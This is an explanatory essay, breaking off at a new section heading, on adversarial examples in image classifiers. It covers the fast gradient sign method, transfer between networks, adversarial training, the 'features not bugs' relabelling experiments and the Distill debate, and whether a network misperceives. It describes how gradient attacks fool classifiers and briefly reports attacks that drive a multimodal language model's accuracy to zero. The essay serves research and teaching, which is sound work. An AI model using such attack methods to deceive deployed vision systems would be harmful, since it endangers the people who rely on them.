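# Adversarial examples as artefacts of deep learning

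## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the question they raise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to change a trained neural network's output, usually while people see no relevant difference. In the best-known cases, a network labels a photograph correctly, a program shifts the photograph's colour values by amounts too small to notice, and the network then gives it a label that looks absurd. This is a security problem wherever software acts on images without a person checking. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) lists passport control, medical scans and automated driving among the uses at risk.

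Adversarial examples also raise the question of what these networks respond to. Most people who see such a picture conclude that the network has misperceived it. They may be right, but there are other explanations. One possibility is that the network is responding to an artefact, a pattern produced by the way it processes images. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a classifier computes.

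### From pixels to scores

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of photographs in ten classes, contains pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one picture is 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for each label it can give. The label with the highest score is its prediction. A last step often converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as the classifier's confidence in each label.

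A deep network computes in layers. The first layer forms many weighted sums of the pixel values, adds a constant to each, and applies a simple fixed function to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, using its own weights and constants. In symbols, layer *l* computes a_l = σ(W_l · a_(l−1) + b_l), where W_l holds the weights, b_l holds the constants, and σ is the fixed function. Without σ, all the layers together could compute only weighted sums of the pixel values plus constants, which a single layer could do.

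A training program sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary weights and a large set of images that people have labelled, such as ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. The program feeds in some images, compares the scores with the labels, and computes a loss, a number that is high when the correct labels came out with low confidence. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

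Nothing in the training procedure refers to ears or fur. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues stress in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any signal that helps to predict the label, including signals that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

An attacker can use the gradient method that trains the network to alter an image instead, keeping the weights fixed. The gradient of the "gibbon" score with respect to the pixels shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower that score, and how steeply. Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate this gradient with little computing power.

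### Small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, and succeeded for every image they tried. In one demonstration, they slightly altered randomly chosen photographs, and the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". They suspected that such images sit in pockets of the space of possible pictures so rare that ordinary testing almost never lands in one.

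A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, which can be shown with a classifier that has no hidden layers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the products and a constant. It outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. One image scores 0.25, so the classifier outputs "cat".

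Now lower by 0.01 every pixel value with a positive weight, and raise by 0.01 every pixel value with a negative one. Each of these changes takes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 off the score, which is negligible. But there are 3,072 of them and they all pull the same way, so the score falls by about 0.31, from 0.25 to roughly −0.06, and the output becomes "dog". No pixel value has moved by more than a hundredth of its range, about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. (Values already at 0 or 1 may have no room to move the right way, which would reduce the total somewhat.)

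In general, if an image has *n* pixel values, the weights have average size *m*, and each value may move by ε, the score can shift by ε × *m* × *n*. The possible shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no value moves by more than ε. The argument holds only if the weights don't shrink as fast as the number of pixels grows and ordinary images don't score too far from zero. An image that scored 3 on the toy classifier would need steps of about 0.1, ten times larger.

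Aimed changes affect the score far more than random ones of the same size. If each pixel value in the toy example went up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.0055. That is some 55 times less than under the aimed change, a factor equal to the square root of 3,072, the number of pixel values. Bastounis and colleagues describe a proof that linear and quadratic classifiers withstand random changes better than worst-case ones by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Experiments also show that aimed changes do more damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly. It classified none correctly after aimed changes less than a tenth as strong.

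Deep networks are not linear, but close to any given image a smooth function behaves almost like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. So the same recipe works, which is to compute the gradient and then move every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, and it produced the picture that most introductions to the subject still use. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and moved each value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

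Attackers now have better methods than the one used in the panda example. Most take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

A perturbation is the change an attacker adds to an input, and claims about adversarial examples mean little without a limit on its size. The most common limit caps the change to any single pixel value. A cap of 8/255 allows each value to move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Other limits cap the perturbation's overall length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or the number of pixels it changes. A limit on the number of pixels still allows a drastic change to one pixel. All these limits are indirect substitutes for the condition that people see no relevant difference.

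### Examples that work on more than one network

A natural first guess is that the panda example results from overfitting. A network with millions of weights can fit chance features of its training images as well as patterns that recur in new ones, and an adversarial example may expose one of those chance features. If overfitting were the full explanation, a perturbation computed on one network should have little effect on a second network trained on different images, because the chance features would differ.

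Szegedy and colleagues checked this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered test images just enough to make a network trained on the first half misclassify them, and gave the altered images to a network trained on the second. The effect was modest, with an error rate of 5.9% against 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they made the alterations about one and a half times as large, the error rate rose to 43%, while equally strong noise produced 2.7%.

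An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, a tendency researchers call transfer. Attackers who cannot see a network's weights exploit this by building a substitute network and using it to compute the perturbation.

Different classifiers also tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit, out of nine possible, 84.6% of the time. We would not expect this much agreement if the errors were accidents of how each classifier was fitted. An ensemble of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, also misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against it, although averaging the networks should have cancelled the errors if each network had its own.

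Their own explanation was that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that causes errors in one network also causes errors in the others. They also found that errors persist over a wide range of step sizes along such a direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets. They acknowledged that linearity does not explain every shared mistake. A much less linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network only 54.3% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues later attributed transfer to the data, arguing that separately trained networks are likely to learn the same predictive features.

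Overfitting may still explain some of the phenomenon. In the MNIST experiment, the enlarged perturbations fooled the network trained on the second half of the images 43% of the time, but fooled a differently built network trained on the same half as the original network 98% of the time. The images a network learned from therefore matter, but transfer makes it unlikely that overfitting to one training set fully explains adversarial examples.

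### Training against the attack

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case perturbed inputs. Each step searches for the permitted perturbation that most increases the loss on the current images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, keeping their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a version that mixed clean and perturbed images of handwritten digits, and it cut the error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly perturbed images hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. The adversarially trained network's average confidence on its mistakes was still high, at 81.4%.

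Networks have become much more robust since then, but a large gap remains between their accuracy on clean images and under attack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs standard attacks on every entry, the best CIFAR-10 network in April 2026 scored 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under perturbations of up to 8/255. The same perturbations cut an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 94.78% to zero. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust network scored 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% at 4/255. Models that take both images and text have the same weakness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that the strongest attack at 8/255 cut the question-answering accuracy of the open model LLaVA from about 54.6% to zero, and that of an adversarially trained version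 from 49.4% to 30.2%.

A network that resists these attacks may still not classify pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four strong adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted better. Each classifier matched the people's choices about half the time, which is chance. This is partly due to the design, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each choice, so the average match rate has to be 50%.

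The more telling result is that 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. So the robust networks share something with human judgement, but they disagree with people about these pictures more often than people disagree with one another.

### What the label "gibbon" could mean

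The arithmetic explains how a small change to an image can move a score so far, but not what the score was tracking. In the toy example the weights were arbitrary, so the direction that turned "cat" into "dog" had nothing to do with cats or dogs. GoogLeNet learned its weights from labelled photographs, including some of gibbons. The faint pattern that raised its "gibbon" score might be one that real photographs of gibbons contain and people overlook. It might also be a meaningless residue of training, or the many layers of weighted sums might have produced it, somewhat as a camera lens produces flare.

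When the network outputs "gibbon", has it made a mistake about the image, responded to noise, found something real, or responded to something that its own processing produced? Calling the output a misperception assumes the first answer, that the network's internal state was about the animal in the picture and got it wrong.

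## Useful features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit also help networks label new, unaltered photographs. If they do, many adversarial examples arise from useful patterns rather than noise, and fixing faults in training will not remove them.

### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a classifier with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. It may measure something people have a word for, such as how furry an animal looks, or it may be a weighted sum of pixel values that means nothing to a person. The researchers shift and scale every feature so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1, because multiplying a feature by ten could otherwise make it look more useful.

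The usefulness of a feature is the average of the label times the feature's value, over the whole distribution from which images and labels come:

usefulness = E[*y* · *f*(*x*)]

This is positive when *f* tends to be above zero for images of class +1 and below zero for images of class −1. If the two classes are equally common, it equals the correlation between feature and label, so it cannot exceed 1. (A feature with a negative correlation is no loss, because the classifier can use −*f* instead.)

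Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

robust usefulness = E[ inf *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ], over all δ in Δ(*x*)

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of permitted perturbations of *x*, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A feature is robust if this average stays above zero. A useful non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but robust usefulness below zero, so the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

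In a deep network, these features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, which the network combines in a weighted sum as its final step. Ordinary training does not account for whether a feature stays useful under small adversarial changes to the input, while adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features, which do not.

The definitions extend to more than two classes. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), a feature for one class is non-robust if it correlates with some other class after the perturbation.

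### A worked example

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel value is 0.01 × *y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. (Pixel values here can be any number, not just 0 to 1.) A single pixel is almost useless for predicting the label. Its correlation with the label is 0.01, and guessing the label from its sign would be right 50.4% of the time.

The sum of all the pixels is much more useful. The label moves the sum up or down by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. So the variance of the sum is 100² + 100² = 20,000, and its standard deviation is about 141. Dividing the sum by 141 gives a feature with variance 1 and a usefulness of 100/141, or about +0.71. The sign of the sum gives the right label 84% of the time.

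Suppose an attacker moves every pixel by 0.02 against the label. This change is a fiftieth of the noise's standard deviation, but it moves the sum by 200. The label's contribution goes from 100 in the right direction to 100 in the wrong one, and the correlation goes from +0.71 to about −0.71. The sum then has the wrong sign 84% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the toy "cat" and "dog" classifier, but that classifier's weights were arbitrary, while this sum carries real information about the label.

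The image could have one more pixel, with the value 1 × *y* plus noise of standard deviation 1. Its correlation with the label is also 0.71, so training only for accuracy does not favour it over the sum. But when the attacker moves it by 0.02, its usefulness falls only to 0.69, so this strong pixel is a robust feature, unlike the sum.

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on how much the attacker may change each pixel. With a limit of 0.005, the sum would keep a usefulness of +0.35 and count as robust. The correlation reverses only when the limit exceeds 0.01, the strength of the signal in each pixel. So a feature is non-robust only relative to a limit, which people chose to approximate what they would not notice. Ilyas and colleagues draw the same conclusion and therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

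A useful feature is also only useful on average, so it can mislead on particular unaltered images. In the example, the sum is wrong 16% of the time without any attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of ordinary test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors on them to non-robust features.

The effect can occur with only two measurements. Suppose both separate the classes equally well, but one is wide and the other narrow. The wide one averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the narrow one averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The most accurate linear classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the wide measurement and 10 for the narrow one. A step of 0.2 therefore shifts the score by 0.2 along the wide measurement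 and by 2 along the narrow one. The attacker's limit is the same in every direction, even though the same step is larger relative to the spread of the data in some directions than in others.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed this mismatch for two classes that follow normal distributions with the same covariance. They proved that, for a given total variance, the attacker gains least when the data vary equally in every direction. They also showed that adversarial training acts as if the data varied more than they do, with proportionally the largest increase in the directions where they vary least. The classifier then relies less on those directions and loses some accuracy.

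### Filtering the training images

If useful non-robust features make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on images without such features should produce a robust network. Nobody can remove these features from photographs directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter them out.

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training, against perturbations with an overall length of up to 0.5. (Spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, that is about 0.009 each, or a little over two brightness levels.)
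2. For each training photograph, they picked a second training photograph at random. They adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps until the robust network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same outputs as for the original photograph.
3. They gave the adjusted picture the original photograph's label.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs, with and without an attack.

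Because the starting photograph is random, anything that remains of it is unrelated to the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should still predict the label. This assumes that adjusting those features doesn't change any others.

As a control, they made another set of pictures the same way, but used an ordinarily trained network as the filter. The table gives the percentage of test photographs each network labelled correctly.

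| How the network was trained | No attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training on the robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on the control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

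The network trained on robustified pictures withstood the weaker attack on 48% of the test photographs, against about 4% for the ordinary network, even though its training included no attacks. Training on the control pictures gave no robustness, so the blending of two photographs cannot explain the result.

The robustness is only partial. Under the weaker attack, a network trained on robustified pictures correctly classified 77% of its own training pictures, 62% of new pictures made the same way, and 48% of ordinary test photographs. So it lost some robustness by overfitting its training pictures, and some because those pictures differ from real photographs.

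This result shows that no single ingredient of deep learning that researchers had blamed for adversarial examples, such as the network's design or the method that adjusts its weights, can be the whole cause. The networks in the table's first and third rows share these ingredients but differ in their training images. The images alone may not explain the difference, because an adversarially trained network produced them and its training shaped what they contain. To check that the images did not simply encode that network's weights, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of other designs on them and got the same results.

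### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Their better-known experiment kept the non-robust features and made everything else useless or misleading.

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. They gave each training photograph a target class. In one version they drew the target at random from the ten classes. In the other they used a fixed rule, which assigned the next class in the list, so that every cat got the target "deer" and every dog the target "frog".
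3. They computed a perturbation, again no longer than 0.5, to make the network output the target class.
4. They saved the altered photograph with the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, every label in the fixed-target dataset is wrong, while about one in ten in the random-target dataset is right by luck. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing from them that helps it classify real photographs. It should score about 10%, which is chance, with random targets and lower with fixed targets, because it would have learned to label dogs as frogs.

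The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that they grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

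The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the classes are very uneven. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the subset, so if the test photographs keep that proportion, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%. But training on the relabelled images wouldn't encourage this, because the random version uses all nine labels about equally often, and the fixed rule turns "dog" into "cat", which would make "cat" the most common label. CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem because its classes are equal in size. The new networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected separately, scoring 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

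The worked example helps explain this result. Suppose the attacker pushes each image towards the opposite class by moving every pixel 0.02, then swaps the label to match. Each of the 10,000 weak pixels now averages 0.01 in the direction of the new label, so their sum correlates with the new label at +0.71, as it did with the old label before the attack. A classifier trained on these images learns that a positive sum means class +1, which is also true of unaltered images. It therefore does well on the real test, even though the training labels would look wrong to someone who looked only at the strong pixel.

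### Why fixed targets are the stronger test

With random targets, the visible content of a photograph doesn't help predict its label, so it doesn't compete with the perturbations as a signal for the network to learn. Fixed targets are a harder test, because the visible content predicts the new label perfectly. Every picture that looks like a dog is labelled "frog", and a network could fit the training set by learning that rule and ignoring the perturbations. It would then get almost every test photograph wrong.

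In the worked example, the strong pixel correlates with the swapped label at about −0.7. A classifier that gave equal weight to the pixel and the sum would learn two associations that cancel on unaltered images, so it would do no better than guessing. Accuracy above chance in the fixed-target version therefore means the network relied more on the perturbations than on what people see.

Ilyas and colleagues measured this on test photographs. The fixed-target network gave the correct label for 43.7% of them, and the label that training had paired with the visible content, such as "frog" for a dog, for 16.2%. The remaining 40% of its answers matched neither label.

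They also built a fixed-target dataset with a robust network in place of the ordinary one. Small perturbations cannot change a robust network's output much, so the altered images should contain few reversed features. A new network trained on them gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. This comparison is some of the best evidence in the paper. The photographs, the rule for the labels and the size limit were the same, but the result reversed when the perturbations came from a network that does not rely on non-robust features.

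### An explanation of transfer

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features. If so, the network designs that are best at learning the non-robust features a given network uses should also be the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made for that network. To test this, the researchers made a fixed-target dataset with a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, and trained networks of five designs on it. They then trained the same five designs on normal data and attacked them with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The designs that had learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the transferred examples. This fits the explanation, but five designs are a small sample, and some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could produce both results.

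### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online machine-learning journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, most with new experiments, as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) answers each comment. Three of the comments directly concern what the relabelling experiments prove.

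Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the random-target network might have learned from robust features. The strong pixel in the worked example shows how this could happen. With random targets, the pixel is at first uncorrelated with the new label, but it gains a correlation of about 0.014 when the attacker moves it 0.02 towards the target. With enough training images, a classifier can detect the sign of even this tiny correlation. On unaltered images, the pixel has its full correlation of 0.71 with the true label. A network could therefore do well on the test by learning from a robust feature that was only weakly correlated with the training labels.

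To measure the leakage, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and trained a new linear classifier that could use only these. Trained on the random-target dataset, it labelled 23.5% of test photographs correctly. Goh compared this with a total of 88% and called it a weak lower bound, since non-linear robust features might leak more. Leakage's share of the total could be smaller than this comparison implies, because chance alone would give 10 of the 23.5 points. It could also be larger if the right total is 63.3%, the figure in Ilyas and colleagues' table for random targets on CIFAR-10. The table's 87.9% is for Restricted ImageNet.

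With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, out of a total of 44%. This is below chance, as expected if the robust features pointed to the wrong class. Goh concluded that the fixed-target result was better supported, and that non-robust features plausibly accounted for most of its accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues agreed and said they had designed the fixed-target dataset partly because of this worry.

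Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without perturbations. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to about 63% accuracy, then had it label the training photographs and discarded those it labelled correctly. A new network trained only on the remaining 18,768 photographs, all unaltered and wrongly labelled, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set.

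In a stranger demonstration, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

Wallace attributes the result of the relabelling experiment to distillation, which means training one network on another's outputs so that it computes something similar. Even wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. On this reading, the experiment is another case of learning from a network's errors, and the perturbations are not essential to it.

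Engstrom and colleagues accepted most of this but denied that it counted against them. The experiment also works between networks of different designs, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights. It must be copying features, and if those features were useless on new photographs, the new network would be too. They suggested that Wallace's first network might have called a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A new network trained on that mistake would learn to associate green with frogs, which helps on real photographs.

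Their reply seems right about usefulness. The test photographs were new to both networks, so memory of the training set cannot explain the accuracy. But Wallace's point limits what the experiment can show about where the features come from, because every label and every perturbation in the relabelled datasets passed through a trained network. The result shows that the network had features that work on new photographs, but not how much those features come from the photographs and how much from the way the network processes them.

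### Adversarial examples that are bugs

In this debate, a bug is a quirk of one trained classifier that reflects no pattern useful for classifying new data. The authors had framed the issue as a choice between two imaginary worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit bugs, and better training would remove them. In World 2, they exploit features that help classify ordinary photographs, so even a network without faults would be vulnerable.

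Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argued that some adversarial examples exploit useful features and others are just bugs. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that would fool one CIFAR-10 network but not a group of others trained for the same task. The resulting perturbations fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from a standard attack with the same size limit transferred 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the non-transferring perturbations. The new network gave the correct label for only 2.5% of test photographs and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible content and got nothing general from the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result. They had never meant to deny that bugs exist, and they saw the failure to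 transfer as further evidence that transfer depends on shared useful features.

Nakkiran's comment also reports a repeat of the original experiment with standard attacks, with less clear-cut results. When the change to each pixel value was capped at 8/255, the new network gave the correct label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4% of the time. When the perturbation's overall length was limited instead, it gave the correct label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content, but these results show that this depends partly on the settings. Even 23.7% is far above the 2.5% from non-transferring perturbations, so the network did learn something about real photographs from the standard ones.

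Bugs can also arise without anyone searching for them. In another experiment, Nakkiran trained a deep network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10% of the images. A simple classifier can do this and withstand perturbations of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The network trained on 10,000 images until it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the training images, but became fragile as its decision boundary bent around the mislabelled ones.

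In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) gave theoretical and experimental evidence that fitting wrong labels is one cause of adversarial vulnerability. They also found that removing the wrong labels was not enough to make networks robust, as one would expect if useful non-robust features are another cause.

Nakkiran also objected to the definitions. For any robust feature, one can construct a second feature that has the same value on every image in the distribution but the opposite value on slightly altered images. The second feature is useful and non-robust by the definition, yet it adds no information about the data beyond what the robust feature provides. Because this construction works for any dataset, the definition doesn't identify a property that only some datasets have. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a related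 construction that mixes a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions are looser than the idea they intended, but reply that their experiments capture it better, at least against Goh's mixture of useful and useless parts in one feature. A perturbation would reverse only the useless part of such a feature. The useful part would stay tied to the original class, so a network trained on fixed targets would learn the wrong association and fail on the test. The network did not fail, so some features in the experiment must have a useful part that is itself fragile. The case therefore rests more on the fixed-target result than on the formal framework.

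### What the participants agreed on

In their replies, the authors listed two "non-claims", which readers had taken them to make but which they had not intended. First, they did not claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Overfitting and other faults can also produce them, but the paper argued that removing such faults will not remove the vulnerability. Second, they did not claim that adversarial examples result purely from the dataset. A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some network designs can learn, so the design may matter too.

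With these clarifications, the authors largely agreed with Goh and Nakkiran on the main facts. Standard attacks change features that help classify new photographs, but other attacks can find perturbations that do not change such features. The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion. Later researchers have kept both categories, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use non-robust features and instead exploit blind spots of a particular set of weights.

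### Why perturbations can teach a network

The experiments showed that networks can learn from perturbations, but not how a pattern that looks like noise can contain so much information. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) offered the first mathematical account in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied a two-class classifier with one hidden layer and assumed that the training images are almost orthogonal, meaning that the pixel-by-pixel products of any two images add up to nearly zero.

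After long enough training, such a network classifies a new image *z* by the sign of a simple sum:

*F*(*z*) = Σ λₙ · *y*ₙ · ⟨*x*ₙ, *z*⟩

Here *x*ₙ is a training image, *y*ₙ is its label, λₙ is a positive weight, and ⟨*x*ₙ, *z*⟩ is the sum of pixel-by-pixel products, which measures how similar the two images are. The more *z* resembles a training image, the further that image moves the score towards its label.

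This score rises fastest when *z* moves in the direction Σ λₙ · *y*ₙ · *x*ₙ, which is a weighted sum of all the training images of class +1 minus a weighted sum of those of class −1. The perturbation therefore contains traces of every training image, but they overlap so much that no single image is recognisable.

When a second network is trained on perturbed images with random labels, its score is the sum of a term from the photographs and their random labels and a term equal to the first network's score *F*(*z*) multiplied by a positive number. Because the labels are random, the photographs' contributions mostly cancel, while the perturbations' contributions all reinforce *F*. With *N* training images of *d* pixel values each, a test image that slightly resembles many of them has a photographs' term of order *d*/*N* at most and a perturbations' term of order *d*/√*N*. The ratio of the second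 term to the first grows with √*N*, so with enough images the second network makes the same decisions as the first. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

Kumano and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with a different type of network. On CIFAR-10, it reached 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones, close to the original 43.7%. Perturbations that changed only a few pixels still gave 54.9% with random targets. They then added perturbations to pure noise instead of photographs, to rule out any useful visible content. The new network still reached 27.9% on handwritten digits, but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level.

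The assumption that images are nearly orthogonal is strong, and with a large training set it forces the perturbations in the theory to be much smaller than those in real attacks. The same team removed this assumption in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024). Their new result holds for any data distribution if the hidden layer is wide enough. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder that matters less as the number of pixels and the training time grow. The two networks provably agree on images far enough from certain decision boundaries and on the same side of them.

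Neither paper fully explains the most important result. The first paper's main theorem for photographs assumes random targets. Its analysis of reversed labels, the two-class equivalent of fixed targets, also assumes that ordinary networks concentrate on non-robust features, which is close to what the fixed-target experiment was meant to establish. Both papers also study shallow networks, where the features in a perturbation are the training images added together. Deep networks compute more complicated features, and the theory does not yet describe how these end up in a perturbation.

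## What it would take for a network to misperceive

The usual verdict that the network misperceives the panda picture rests on roughly this reasoning:

1. The altered picture shows a panda.
2. By outputting "gibbon", the network represents the picture as showing a gibbon.
3. To represent something as being some way it is not is to misperceive it.
4. So the network misperceives the picture.

Each step before the conclusion can be challenged. Step 1 needs a standard for what a picture shows after someone has changed its pixels. Step 2 treats the label with the highest score as a claim about the picture. Step 3 is too broad, because some errors about what we see are not errors of perception.

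### What makes a label correct

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) uses the working rule that a label is wrong if it differs from the one people gave the unaltered photograph. The researchers assumed that their changes were too small to alter the true class. They needed such a rule because, if a mistake were simply a departure from human judgement, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition. Some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The correct label for a picture is harder to define, especially when the picture has been altered and no longer matches any real scene.

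This rule works when several standards of correctness agree. We could judge the network's output by what was in front of the camera, by what people say the picture shows, or by the label that training rewarded for that picture. For ordinary photographs, these standards nearly always give the same answer.

They differ for the fixed-target dataset, in which every dog photograph is perturbed towards "frog" and labelled "frog". Suppose three networks all output "frog" for one of these pictures.

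| Network that outputs "frog" | By what stood in front of the camera | By what people say | By what training rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original photographs and labels | Wrong | Wrong | No answer, because training never covered the altered picture |
| Adversarially trained on the original photographs | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, because training rewarded "dog" under every permitted change |
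| Trained on the relabelled pictures | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The picture and the output are the same in every row, and only the networks' histories differ. Training penalised the network in the last row for outputting "dog" on this same picture.

Reward in training is a poor standard for perception, however. If someone labels a photograph of a wolf "husky" by mistake, training rewards "husky", but a network that memorises the mistake has not seen the wolf correctly. The standard also gives no answer for the ordinary network, which is the one that the usual verdict is about. We could reply that the purpose of training was to label new photographs correctly, but then "correctly" has to mean something other than what training rewarded. (A network's history might still help to fix what its internal states are about, which is a matter for theories of representational content.)

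What people say is a better standard, but people don't always agree, so for some images it gives no single answer. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of handwritten digits that were close to a network's boundary between two labels, or that two networks labelled differently. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 of these images, and people disagreed noticeably about more than half of them. Some people read a "3" where others read a "5". Some of the disagreement reflected consistent differences between people, because a network tuned to one person's answers predicted that person's choices about 5 percentage points better than a network tuned to the whole group.

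### Pictures that depict nothing in particular

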